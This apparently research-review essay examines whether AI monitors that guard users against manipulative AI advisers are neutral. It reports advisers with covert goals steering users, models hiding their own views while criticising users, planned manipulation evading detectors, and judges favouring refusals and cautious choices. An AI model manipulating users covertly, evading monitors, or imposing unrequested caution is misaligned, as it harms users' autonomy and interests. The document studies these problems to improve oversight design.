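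Claude Sonnet and Muse look almost identical in the table, but when they had to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. A designer who wanted an impartial monitor and checked only how balanced each model's advice was would miss this difference. Muse's leanings might still appear in a different task.

The models pushed their own views more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy. Companies publish tests of political bias, but Pradhan and colleagues found no comparable test for moral advice. Some of their moral questions do have a fairly clear answer. In one, an executive could secretly look at a competitor's confidential plans before making an investment. A model that advises against this regardless of what the user thinks is giving good advice, so a high m on such a question isn't a concern.

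When the user's view was the opposite of the model's, 46% of the hypothetical replies criticised the user's view one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the two agreed. In 85% of all the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a view of its own. Claude Sonnet disclosed its view in 42% of its critical replies, Grok in 1% and Muse in none.

The 85% probably overstates how much was hidden from users, because a flat "No" counts as undisclosed unless the model presents it as its own opinion. Someone who reads that governments should not cancel student debt knows the reply goes against their view. Replies that look like even-handed help are more worrying, since the user has no reason to discount them. In the advice requests, where the user had a real decision to make, disclosure roughly doubled but was still only 15%. The replies also followed the user less, with d about half a point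 lower and m much the same.

Pradhan and colleagues could examine the internal activations of the three open-weight models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on these activations to tell whether the model's own position matched the user's. The probe worked even where the replies gave little sign of this. For Ministral, which followed users on policy more closely than any other model, it was right 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%. The researchers then pushed the activations away from the model's own side. This reversed the replies of Qwen (from an average of +1.29 to −1.76) and Ministral, but barely changed those of Muse. The same push had little effect when the models had been told to argue a particular side.

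A model can therefore register whether it agrees with something without this affecting what it writes. Whether its agreement affects the writing depends on the task, so it remains unclear what happens with a monitor. A monitor with narrow instructions, such as to look for false urgency, may keep its opinions out as completely as a model told to argue an assigned position. The warden had to judge whether the user was being "swayed inappropriately" and then recommend an action, which is much closer to giving advice. Testing a given monitor on mirrored pairs of honest arguments could show whether it behaves more like a model arguing an assigned position or one giving advice.

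The study has limits even as evidence about advisers. Each kind of request used one English template and a single exchange, and every user stated a leaning. LLM judges did all the scoring. They agreed closely with each other, but nobody has yet compared their scores with human ones.

### Do judges rate refusals more highly than people do?

LLM judges seem to value caution more than users do, at least when it takes the form of a refusal. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) distinguishes ethical refusals, in which a chatbot cites harm or another moral concern, from technical ones, in which it lacks something like live data. LLM judges rated the ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did, but Pasch found no such gap for technical refusals. This contrast makes the result more convincing, because a judge that rated all responses generously, or gave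 little weight to helpfulness, would have overrated both kinds.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that direct refusals consistently produced the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the reply, while the intent behind the request explained almost none. An LLM judge that rates a well-reasoned refusal highly may be applying a standard that few users share.

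A smaller comparison points the same way. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a paper on refusals that draw on psychology, had two people and an LLM judge rate 50 responses. The judge scored the responses' psychological grounding 0.56 points higher than one person did and 0.94 higher than the other. The researchers suspect that the people applied psychological theory in general, while the judge assessed whether the response was reasonable given the little that the query revealed. They leave open which standard is better. This is weaker evidence than Pasch's, because a judge that was lenient about everything would produce the same gap.

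Suppose one honest adviser recommends Fund A and another declines to recommend anything because investing is risky. A monitor with this bias would rate the adviser who declined more highly. It might still not flag the other adviser as manipulative, and the bias could be harmless if the monitor only compared messages with a list of manipulation tactics. The bias would matter more if the monitor recommended an action, because it might also favour the user's own forms of refusal, such as turning down the fund or putting off the decision.

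Judges also differ on moral questions, so choosing a model can decide a question of values without anyone noticing. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems that detect hate speech, using 1.3 million generated sentences, a minority of them neutral or positive. They found that the choice of system "fundamentally determines" the outcome. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the targeted group, while the other systems seemed to judge sentences by their overall sentiment.

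Both rules are defensible. Some people think a slur does harm in any context, while others think the meaning of the whole sentence matters. Monitors will face similar choices, such as whether flattery is objectionable in itself or only when the adviser uses it to sell something.

### Whose judgments does a judge reproduce?

People from different backgrounds also disagree about what is rude, over-familiar or offensive, and a monitor has to make similar judgments. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked whose judgments LLM judges reproduce. They had 23 open-weight models rate 7,210 English texts that 971 people had already rated on five-point scales: tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and work emails for politeness.

 

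They compared the whole spread of ratings, because averages can hide disagreement. One Reddit comment contained a swear word and expressed the hope that men would stop telling women what they can do with their bodies. All four men who rated it chose the second or third point on the scale. Of the four women, two chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. The two groups have the same average, but a judge could match one closely and the other badly. The researchers therefore measured similarity as

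s = 1 − EMD / 4

where EMD, the earth mover's distance, is how many points one would have to move each rating, on average, to turn one set of ratings into the other. For these men and women it is 1, so s is 0.75. Identical sets would score 1.

When the models weren't told whose view to take, they generally matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. In the versions with chat training, the average gap in s between White and Black raters was 0.047, equivalent to moving about one rating in five by an extra point. The models also matched people with a college degree better than those with less education or a graduate degree. They matched men and women about equally well.

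Occhipinti and colleagues added a short profile of the rater to the prompt to tell the judge whose view to take. For chat-trained models, this improved the match between the judge's ratings and those of White people and men, among others, but worsened it for Black people, Asian people and women. These gains and losses cancelled out, so the average match barely changed. The match fell most for Black raters, by 0.033. On offensiveness alone, it fell by 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women.

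The models appear to have followed stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but giving the models a Black rater's profile raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but a woman's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. With profiles, versions of the same models without chat training improved for every group, which makes chat training a likely cause. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from the profiles.

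A monitor with these tendencies could fail some users in two ways. If it has no profile of the user, it might miss pressure that a Black user would notice, or flag a way of talking that the user is used to. If its profile says the user is a woman, it might predict that she will take offence and warn her about messages it would let pass for a man. However, all three tasks concern single texts in English, and people might agree more about manipulation than about offence.

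### Does it matter who wrote the message?

A company can give an AI adviser a name or persona that suggests a race or gender. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such cues affect a judge's verdicts. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, contains pairs of one better and one worse answer, including 327 pairs for gender and 297 for race. The researchers added a line such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the better answer and counted how often a judge that had originally chosen correctly switched to the worse one.

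| Type of judge | Judges tested | Switched after a gender cue: range (average) | Switched after a race cue: range (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat models | 7 | 9–22% (16%) | 13–30% (21%) |
| Models fine-tuned to write judgments | 4 | 17–28% (23%) | 20–40% (28%) |
| Reward models | 7 | 15–35% (26%) | 18–55% (32%) |

Reward models, which companies use to train chatbots, give each answer a single score. They did worst on average, so training could pass their biases on to the chatbots.

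These rates reflect more than prejudice. A judge may mark down an answer to a technical question that opens with "I am a woman" because the opening is odd and irrelevant. Some judges also change their verdicts at random. A judge that chose at random would switch away from half of its correct choices, and JudgeLM-7B, which switched on 40% of the race pairs, was initially right about only 58% of them.

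Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, controlled for both problems. They tested seven ordinary LLM judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. In the diversity test, they added a note to one of two answers that gave the assistant's "true identity" as, for example, female, Black, Muslim or a refugee. In a control note, they called the assistant a software engineer instead. They also sent the original prompts twice to see how many verdicts changed by chance.

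In the median typed decision model, the identity notes changed about 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, and the software engineer note changed about 4. The effect did not differ among the six groups. The small effect came from adding any note at all, which casts doubt on how much of the switching in JudgeBiasBench was due to gender or race. Lukassen and colleagues warn against reading this as proof of fairness, because people's identities usually show in names, dialect or topics rather than in one artificial sentence.

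The way an answer was written mattered far more. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone reduced the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%, and the LLM judges from 2026 had the same bias. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. Still, a monitor looks for emotional pressure, so it could easily make the same mistake about an honest adviser with an emotional style.

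The most obvious part of an AI adviser's identity is its brand. Three of the eight typed decision models favoured an answer when it was attributed to a famous model and the competing answer was attributed to an old one, while none of the five LLM judges from 2026 did. A monitor with this bias might trust a well-known company's adviser more than a newcomer's, even if both sent the same message.

A bad reputation can lower an author's score more than a demographic label does. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had LLM judges score answers from 1 to 10, with and without a note about the author. Notes that linked the author to a disfavoured group, such as "provided by an extremist", lowered the scores given by one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.94 points on average. The drop was about half a point on school maths problems and two points on questions about social bias.

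Some suspicion of an extremist's political advice is reasonable, since an author's aims are evidence about manipulation. That doesn't justify the penalty on maths problems. Notes that linked the author to a well-regarded group also lowered scores, by about 0.2 points, so part of the penalty probably came from the presence of a note, as in the typed decision models.

These experiments support the worry that a monitor will suspect some advisers more than others, mainly because of their style or reputation. There is much weaker evidence that a current judge would treat an adviser more harshly because of its stated race or gender.

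### Does it matter who the user is?

The closest evidence on unequal treatment of users comes from chatbots' own safety training. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two small open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, the same 2,219 prompts while varying who the user appeared to be. The prompts were unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, such as one on criticism of anarchism. In some versions, the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man, and in others only the dialect of the request hinted at who he was.

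The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, but almost never when the user wrote in African American or Singaporean English. Their replies to dialect speakers were also closer to the original Wikipedia text, but contained more negative content, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training makes the models react to explicit identity words but largely miss identity conveyed only by dialect.

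The comparison between stated identities is easier to interpret because those prompts differ by a single word. The dialect prompts also differ in tone. One begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and its casual, insistent tone may have made the models more compliant regardless of the dialect. Haq and Saldías wrote these prompts with a language model's help and checked them against linguistic guidelines, but they accept that real speakers might write differently.

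This work builds on earlier research that found a similar pattern in other models. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B gave less accurate answers when a short biography described the user as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States. They also withheld information more often and were more likely to be condescending.

A protective monitor would see both stated identities and dialect in the user's replies. If it reacted as these chatbots did, users who mentioned being Black would get more warnings, including more false ones, and users who wrote in dialect would get fewer, even when they needed them. But refusing a request and warning about an adviser are different decisions, and a model could treat groups unequally in one but not the other.

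Bias can depend on which group a conversation is about, as well as on who is speaking. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that refused to write stereotypes about Mexican people but listed some about French people. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found uneven protection across prompts that targeted racial, religious, gender and disability groups, which overall toxicity scores had hidden. It also notes that toxicity classifiers often flag harmless text because it mentions a protected group. A monitor that did the same could raise false alarms when an honest adviser discussed a user's religion or disability, and the users who most needed to discuss those subjects would get the most false alarms.

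Unequal protection is also easy to overlook. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that some bias audits discard refusals before scoring a model's answers, although a model can treat two groups differently by declining to answer one of them. Similarly, auditors who read only a monitor's warnings might find them all fair and miss that it stayed silent while an adviser manipulated other users. They would need to include the conversations in which the monitor stayed silent and calculate, for each group of users, how often it caught manipulation and how often it raised a false alarm. From these two rates, they could tell whether the monitor's threshold or its sensitivity differed between groups.

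## Can a monitor detect manipulation without deciding what is good for the user?

A monitor can detect some kinds of manipulation, such as a false statement about a fee, without determining which fund would suit the user. But to classify an adviser's emphasis on Fund A as excessive, or the user as "being swayed inappropriately", it needs some view of what deserved emphasis or what should have influenced the user. Pressure and emotional appeals are harder to classify. A monitor can detect them, but it may need a view of the user's interests to determine whether using them was wrong.

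### Process and outcome

A process definition identifies manipulation by how the influence works, for example through false claims, hidden incentives, pressure or exploited weaknesses. An outcome definition requires that the user ends up worse off. Even a fair process can end badly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* gives the example of someone who follows good advice to serve a child a nutritious meal, without knowing the child is allergic to an ingredient.

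As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A court can examine the harm afterwards, but a monitor has to decide during the conversation, before the outcome is known.

An outcome test also needs a standard for "worse off". The mechanisms paper calls outcome harm "highly contextual", since advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. Similarly, talking a user out of Fund A and into Fund B helps them if their coefficient of risk aversion is 2 but harms them if it is 0.33.

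Akbulut and colleagues faced this difficulty in their finance experiment. British and American participants divided 1,000 pounds or dollars between a steady fund, which might gain about 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, and a riskier fund, which might gain or lose 25% or more. The model's covert goal was to promote one of the two. The researchers counted a move towards the promoted fund, whichever it was, as a success for the model and used these moves as a proxy for harm.

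The fund descriptions did not give the odds of a good year. If half of all years are good, the steady fund returns 3% on average and the riskier one returns 0% (taking its 25% as exact), so a push towards the riskier fund hurts anyone who doesn't enjoy risk. If four in five years are good, the averages are 6% and 15%, and the same push helps a risk-neutral investor but may still hurt a cautious one. The experiment measures influence well, but it can't show who was harmed. Researchers had to use some proxy for harm because they can't ethically inflict serious losses on participants.

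The evidence that manipulative processes predict large effects is poor, so a monitor may not be able to watch the process and ignore the outcome. In the public policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was instructed to use such cues, compared with 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Yet the two versions often changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of belief, although the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting.

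*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. The study measured the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after a conversation with an AI adviser, then scored the conversations with prompts from four earlier detection projects. The scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. A monitor that detects manipulative tactics perfectly may therefore still be poor at telling which users need help.

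Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of manipulation should include harm. Anne Barnhill holds that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically against their interests. Robert Noggle leaves out self-interest but still holds that the manipulator leads someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion. A monitor can use truth and evidence to judge whether a belief is faulty, but there is no comparable public standard for how much someone should want an extra 100 or fear losing it.

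### Which criteria can a monitor check?

False claims are the easiest case. If an adviser says that Fund A has no exit fee and the fund's documents list one, a monitor with access to the documents can point out the contradiction. This is as useful to a bold investor as to a cautious one. Several tactics that sound psychological are also factual claims, such as "this offer closes tonight", "most people your age choose this fund" and "you can't lose". The watchdog's anthropomorphization category similarly includes false claims. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had their chatbot claim lived memories it did not have, such as the smell of bread.

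However, the monitor needs the facts, and the warden had only the conversation. If a monitor can't verify a deadline, it can flag it as unverified, which is less useful than checking it but still neutral. A monitor could also be biased in which claims it checks. If it checked every claim about Fund A's returns and none about Fund B's safety, all its warnings could be true and still push users towards B.

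Checking for hidden incentives doesn't require a view of the user's interests either. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them, whether or not that objective suits them. In practice, a monitor usually can't see the objective, though a public record sometimes helps. In the warden experiment's investment scenario, each fund paid the broker a different fee, so a monitor with the fee schedule could have told users which recommendation earned the broker most.

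Knowing the adviser's incentive doesn't show that the advice is bad, since the fund with the highest fee may also be the best one. Shen and colleagues gave some of their advisers hidden goals that were meant to benefit the user. Smith and colleagues' definition of manipulation would cover those advisers too, but a user who reads the word "manipulation" will probably assume that the adviser is working against them. Naming the incentive informs the user without implying that.

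To detect pressure, a monitor can count how often the adviser returns to a point after the user has said no. But an honest adviser also does this when the user has misread the odds. The repetition counts as pressure if the user had already understood the adviser's reason and rejected it, but not if the user never understood it. The monitor can find out which by asking the user, without deciding which fund the user should choose.

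The watchdog's category of "sneaking" is harder to apply neutrally. It means introducing a topic the user never raised as though it followed naturally. The transcript shows whether the user raised the topic, but an honest adviser may do the same when bringing up an exit fee the user forgot to ask about. To tell the two apart, the monitor has to decide whether the topic mattered to the user.

The criterion that is hardest for a monitor to apply while staying neutral about risk is whether an adviser is exploiting a weakness. The mechanisms paper says manipulation can exploit mental shortcuts, and gives as an example people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Suppose an adviser dwells on the possibility that Fund A will pay only 40. The adviser is exploiting the user's dislike of that outcome if it is a bias, but telling them what they most need to know if it is a considered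 preference. The user could say "I'd hate to end up with 40" in either case, so the monitor can't apply the criterion without deciding whether this attitude to risk is a mistake.

The same goes for appeals to fear. The paper accepts that good decisions can take account of emotion, so frightening information isn't manipulative in itself. A monitor can check whether the adviser exaggerated the danger. But if the odds are correct, how much someone ought to fear an even chance of receiving only 40 depends on their attitude to risk.

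Selective emphasis, which the paper lists as "cherry-picking", has a similar problem. Any adviser who describes two funds leaves out most facts. A risk-neutral user needs to hear about the averages and a very cautious one about the worst cases, so a fair selection for one would be slanted for the other. A monitor could instead check whether the adviser stated a fixed list of facts, such as each fund's payoffs, odds and fees. Somebody has to choose the list, but they can publish it and apply it to every fund.

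The warden's "swayed inappropriately" offers no such list of facts to check.

### How well do people and models agree?

The watchdog study doesn't show that people agree best on the factual criteria, though one might expect this if only some criteria depend on values. Its two coders read 51 messages meant to be manipulative, and the table shows how often each assigned the intended category.

| Category | Messages | Coder 1 | Coder 2 |
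|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Brand bias | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Claims to feelings or memories | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Flattery | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Sneaking | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Agreement was perfect in the category that depends most openly on a view of people's interests. The numbers are small, and they also reflect how faithfully the chatbot followed its script. The harmful messages were blatant. The chatbot encouraged travellers to indulge in high-calorie food because they were on holiday, or suggested putting client names in a presentation. Two researchers with a shared codebook can easily agree that such advice is harmful, but a traveller visiting Paris for the pastries might disagree about the food. High agreement can come from shared values as well as from clear facts, so it doesn't show that a monitor is neutral.

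People agree less when they have to rate how manipulative something is. *CogManip* (2026) compared scores from an AI judge and human annotators on 1,680 dialogues. The judge's scores mostly fell between 20 and 40, while some annotators used the whole range from 0 to 120. After putting everyone's scores on a common scale, the researchers found a correlation of 0.459, which they call strong evidence of consistency. The correlation is certainly not a coincidence, but the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones (0.459² ≈ 0.21). The rescaling also removed differences in how harshly each annotator scored, even though a monitor's alarm threshold depends on how harsh the scoring is.

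Published datasets can overstate how much people agree on what counts as manipulation. *CLAIM* (2025), which covers manipulation in courtroom dialogue, describes manipulation as inherently subjective and tries to include only cases where a majority of annotators agreed. This makes the training data cleaner but removes the cases where a monitor's own values would matter most.

How the question is put to the model also matters. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) had language models play users and advisers, then asked a detector whether each adviser was manipulative. When asked for a yes-or-no answer, the detector almost never flagged an honest adviser but missed 73% of the malicious ones. When it instead gave a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted scores above a low threshold of 2 as manipulative, it missed only 20%.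 The detector had evidently detected signs of manipulation in many conversations that it cleared when answering yes or no, so those answers had an alarm threshold built in.

Detection worked best for financial decisions. Pi and colleagues suspect that misleading investment claims are easier to spot than tactics in social or ethical dilemmas, which fits the idea that factual criteria are easier to apply. However, advisers that planned their approach received lower manipulation scores, and the simulated users complied with them more. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer advisers are probably better at planning. A monitor that flagged only checkable falsehoods would stay neutral but could miss the most effective manipulation.

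### A classifier for real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had to draw this line at a much larger scale. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations between people and Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could disempower the user. They define disempowerment as leaving someone with false beliefs or with value judgments that are not authentically their own, or leading them to act against their values.

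In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could wrongly convince them that the land is degraded scrub. It could pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature when they don't hold that view. Or it could draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

This is an outcome definition, but it judges the outcome by the user's own values. That keeps the monitor from imposing its own view of the good, but only if it has information about what the user values, which transcripts seldom provide. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured the potential for disempowerment. Their ratings for value judgments depend on who makes the judgment. A conversation gets the lowest rating if the assistant helps users clarify their own values, and the highest if the user systematically hands moral judgment over to it. The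 classifier can therefore rate a conversation about leaving a partner by whether the assistant made that judgment for the user, without determining whether the user should leave.

In effect, the researchers define the problem by its outcome but measure it by process. Their measure still treats deciding for oneself as safer than deferring to someone else. They acknowledge that deference is often harmless, as when a patient trusts a doctor. But a monitor that warned about all deference would annoy people who had sensibly chosen to rely on an expert.

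About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and the rates for value judgments and actions were lower. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. When beliefs were at risk, the assistant had usually endorsed what the user already thought and had seldom made something up. A monitor that looked only for new falsehoods from the assistant would miss many of these cases.

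Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate and severe). Agreement within one level is easy to reach on such a short scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The researchers also warn against treating their rates as precise.

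Users' reactions don't reliably show which conversations were harmful. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Regret is a better sign, and some users expressed it after sending messages that Claude had drafted, with phrases like "it wasn't me". But regret comes too late for a warning. It would also be misleading for investments, since a person may regret a good gamble that lost.

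Under the same scheme, a protective monitor's note that tells the user to choose Fund B would count as a potential distortion of the user's actions, because it makes the decision for them. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its value judgments for theirs, "however well-intentioned" it is.

### Warning someone about an unsafe bridge

Soft paternalism permits interfering with a person's choice for their own good only when the choice isn't fully their own, for example because they are misinformed or under pressure. Hard paternalism also permits overriding a free and informed choice.

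In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could seize him without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Mill's next case is much closer to Fund A. If the bridge is only risky, he argued, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger, so others should warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child or not in his right mind.

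Joel Feinberg developed this into a general theory in *Harm to Self* (1986). On his view, others may interfere with a dangerous choice if it is substantially involuntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is voluntary. If the person knows what they are doing and is acting freely, others must let them go ahead.

A monitor that tells the user about the undisclosed exit fee is like someone warning the man about the bridge. Asking whether the user realises that Fund A pays only 40 half the time is a brief check of the kind Feinberg allows. If the user answers correctly and still wants Fund A, a monitor that then recommends Fund B is no longer protecting their understanding but trying to replace their judgment. Some philosophers would not call this paternalism, because a monitor can't force anyone to do anything. But the warden's effect on users with honest advisers suggests that a monitor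 can change decisions without force.

Feinberg's distinction suits a monitor because, on the soft view, the monitor only has to judge whether someone understands a choice and makes it freely, which is mostly a matter of fact. It never has to make a value judgment about whether the choice is good for them.

### Do higher stakes bring the caution back?

This neat division faces a serious objection. Feinberg thought that the riskier and less reversible a choice is, the more voluntary it has to be before others should stand aside. This is plausible, since we would want to be surer that a friend had thought things through before selling a house than before buying a hat. But a monitor that follows this rule will still apply its own caution by holding risky choices to a higher standard. It will question users who choose Fund A and let those who choose Fund B pass.

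Medical ethicists have argued about the same problem. *Deciding for Others* (1989), by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, defended a sliding scale on which a patient needs greater capacity to make a more dangerous decision. Critics reply that a patient could then count as competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, even though they understand both options equally well. A user could likewise count as competent to choose Fund B but not Fund A.

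The objection works against a monitor that measures the stakes by how widely the payoffs vary. A monitor could instead measure them by what the user would lose through a misunderstanding. A risk-neutral user who chooses Fund B by mistake loses 20 on average. A user with a coefficient of 2 who chooses Fund A by mistake loses the equivalent of 33. Both mistakes matter, so both choices deserve a check. But these figures depend on the user's attitude to risk, so the monitor can't calculate the stakes without using the information it was meant to avoid. Reversibility is easier to assess, because whether the user can withdraw the money next month is a matter of fact.

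A more promising reply is that high stakes may justify more questions, but the standard for a good answer should stay the same. If a user can state both funds' payoffs and odds and says that nobody is pressuring them, the monitor has little left to find out, however large the sum. A monitor that keeps asking is wearing the user down, which is one of the tactics it is supposed to detect.

Some bias would remain even then. Questions take effort, so a user who is questioned only when choosing Fund A may give up and take Fund B. Asking the same questions about both funds would remove that difference, but it would also bother people who made an easy choice. The objection is therefore right that soft paternalism isn't completely neutral. But extra questions distort a decision much less than a recommendation does, and a designer can measure how many users they put off. The monitor still needs an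 attitude to risk if it has to recommend something to a user who hasn't revealed one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written about autonomy

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its assistants, forbid an assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis. The Model Spec also says that if a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, the assistant should briefly say so and then respect the user's final decision. This is close to Feinberg's view, since the assistant may check that the user has noticed the conflict but may not keep resisting.

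Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives the user's wellbeing a more explicit role. It tells Claude to care about people's long-term flourishing, but describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. Unlike a strict soft paternalist, then, Claude may sometimes let a person's welfare count against a free and informed choice.

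Both companies wrote these rules for assistants, and some are harder for a monitor to apply to another AI. An assistant following OpenAI's rule can check its own reasons for stressing Fund A, but a monitor sees only that the adviser stressed the fund and has to infer why.

Anthropic's constitution also suggests a test that a designer could apply to the monitor. It treats influence as suspect if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing it, or would expect the person to be upset to learn of it. Many users would be upset to learn that a monitor they trusted to spot manipulation had been steering them towards safer funds. A designer who knows of such a leaning should remove it or tell users about it before they start.

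## Whose attitude to risk should count when the user's is unknown?

A monitor that tells a user to choose Fund B over Fund A assumes some attitude to risk, often without any information about the user's. It could try to learn the user's attitude, or it could default to the average person's, to risk neutrality, or to the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Philosophers have argued for each of these options, but mostly for cases where one person chooses for another, as a doctor does for an unconscious patient. The arguments for a fixed default are weaker when the user makes the choice and the monitor only comments on it.

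### The user's own attitude

The case for following the person's own attitude to risk is best developed in medicine, where doctors defer to patients about how bad a symptom or side effect would be. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, argues that the two usual reasons for this deference also apply to risk. Respect for autonomy requires a doctor who decides for a patient to come as close as possible to the decision the patient would make, which depends partly on how much risk the patient would accept. Concern for wellbeing supports the same conclusion, because people's preferences, including those about risk, are usually good evidence of what is good for them. Studies that Makins cites found that doctors' own attitudes to risk affect their clinical decisions, so the problem predates AI.

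Makins makes an exception for people who dislike their own attitude to risk, such as a habitual gambler who wishes he were more careful, or a timid person who regrets always playing safe. A doctor should follow the attitude these people would like to have. A monitor that learned from the gambler's past bets would learn the wrong attitude.

Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) finds a strong case for deferring to people's attitudes to risk if they care about risk for its own sake, but an unclear case if their attitude is only a strategy for getting other things they want. Suppose one treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years, while another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. The patient would have chosen the first, but the doctor chooses the second and the patient loses no years. If the patient was cautious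 only as a strategy for living longer, the doctor has given them everything they wanted. But if they disliked the gamble itself, the doctor imposed something they objected to, even though it turned out well. People's actual attitudes may well be a mixture of the two.

### Why not use the average?

When a user's attitude to risk is unknown, the average attitude seems a natural guess. Thoma reports that the philosopher Tobey Scharding proposes the average as the standard for public risks, because it would be unworkable to follow each person's attitude separately. That is reasonable for a flood barrier, which has to be the same height for everyone, but a monitor can treat each user differently.

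The average can also suit few of the people it is meant to represent. If half of a monitor's users have a coefficient of risk aversion of 0 and half have 2, the average is 1, and the monitor will recommend Fund B to all of them. This is right for the cautious half, but costs each of the others 20 on average. The two meta-analyses of risk aversion also showed that the average varies with the behaviour researchers study.

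### Buchak's argument for caution

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) imagines choosing a treatment for an acquaintance whose shoulder pain is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but would slightly ease a pulled muscle. People could reasonably choose either for themselves. But Buchak thinks you should choose ice for the acquaintance, whatever you would choose for yourself, because you can't subject someone to a risk that you aren't sure he would take.

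Attitudes to risk differ from tastes. If you are buying an acquaintance an ice cream, it helps to know that most people prefer chocolate. But Buchak argues that if you are deciding whether to apply heat to the acquaintance, learning that most people would take the risk wouldn't justify it if a sizeable minority would refuse. This also counts against using the average attitude to risk.

Buchak concludes that when we decide for someone, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". "Within reason" excludes the attitude of someone who never travels by car for fear of an accident. It also excludes considering only the worst case, so heat would be the right choice if a pulled muscle were very unlikely.

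To apply this to the two funds, we need Buchak's way of measuring caution, which differs from the coefficient γ. For a gamble with two outcomes, it starts with the worse outcome and adds a share of the possible improvement:

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

Here u is the utility of an outcome, p is the probability of the better outcome, and r is the person's risk function. A risk-neutral person has r(p) = p, while a cautious person gives the improvement less weight than its probability. The coffee drinker from the first section who hates to give up a guaranteed cup is cautious in this way.

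Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports that Buchak would consider it reasonable to care about the worse half of the possibilities up to roughly five times as much as the better half. At that limit, r(0.5) is 1/6. If utility rises in proportion to money, Fund A is then worth 40 + 1/6 × 160, or about 67, the same as its value to someone with a coefficient of 2. A monitor that followed Buchak's principle would therefore recommend Fund B to every user whose attitude it didn't know. It would do so until Fund A's better payoff rose from 200 to 400, when Fund A would pay 220 on average, more than twice as much as Fund B.

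Defaulting to caution can mean giving up a lot on behalf of someone who may not be cautious at all. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a set of three papers for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, objects that the principle counts the harm of exposing people to bad outcomes but ignores the harm of depriving them of good ones. A client whose financial planner was too cautious can complain of losing a chance at something they valued. Treating this complaint as less important than one about a bad outcome already assumes a good deal of risk aversion.

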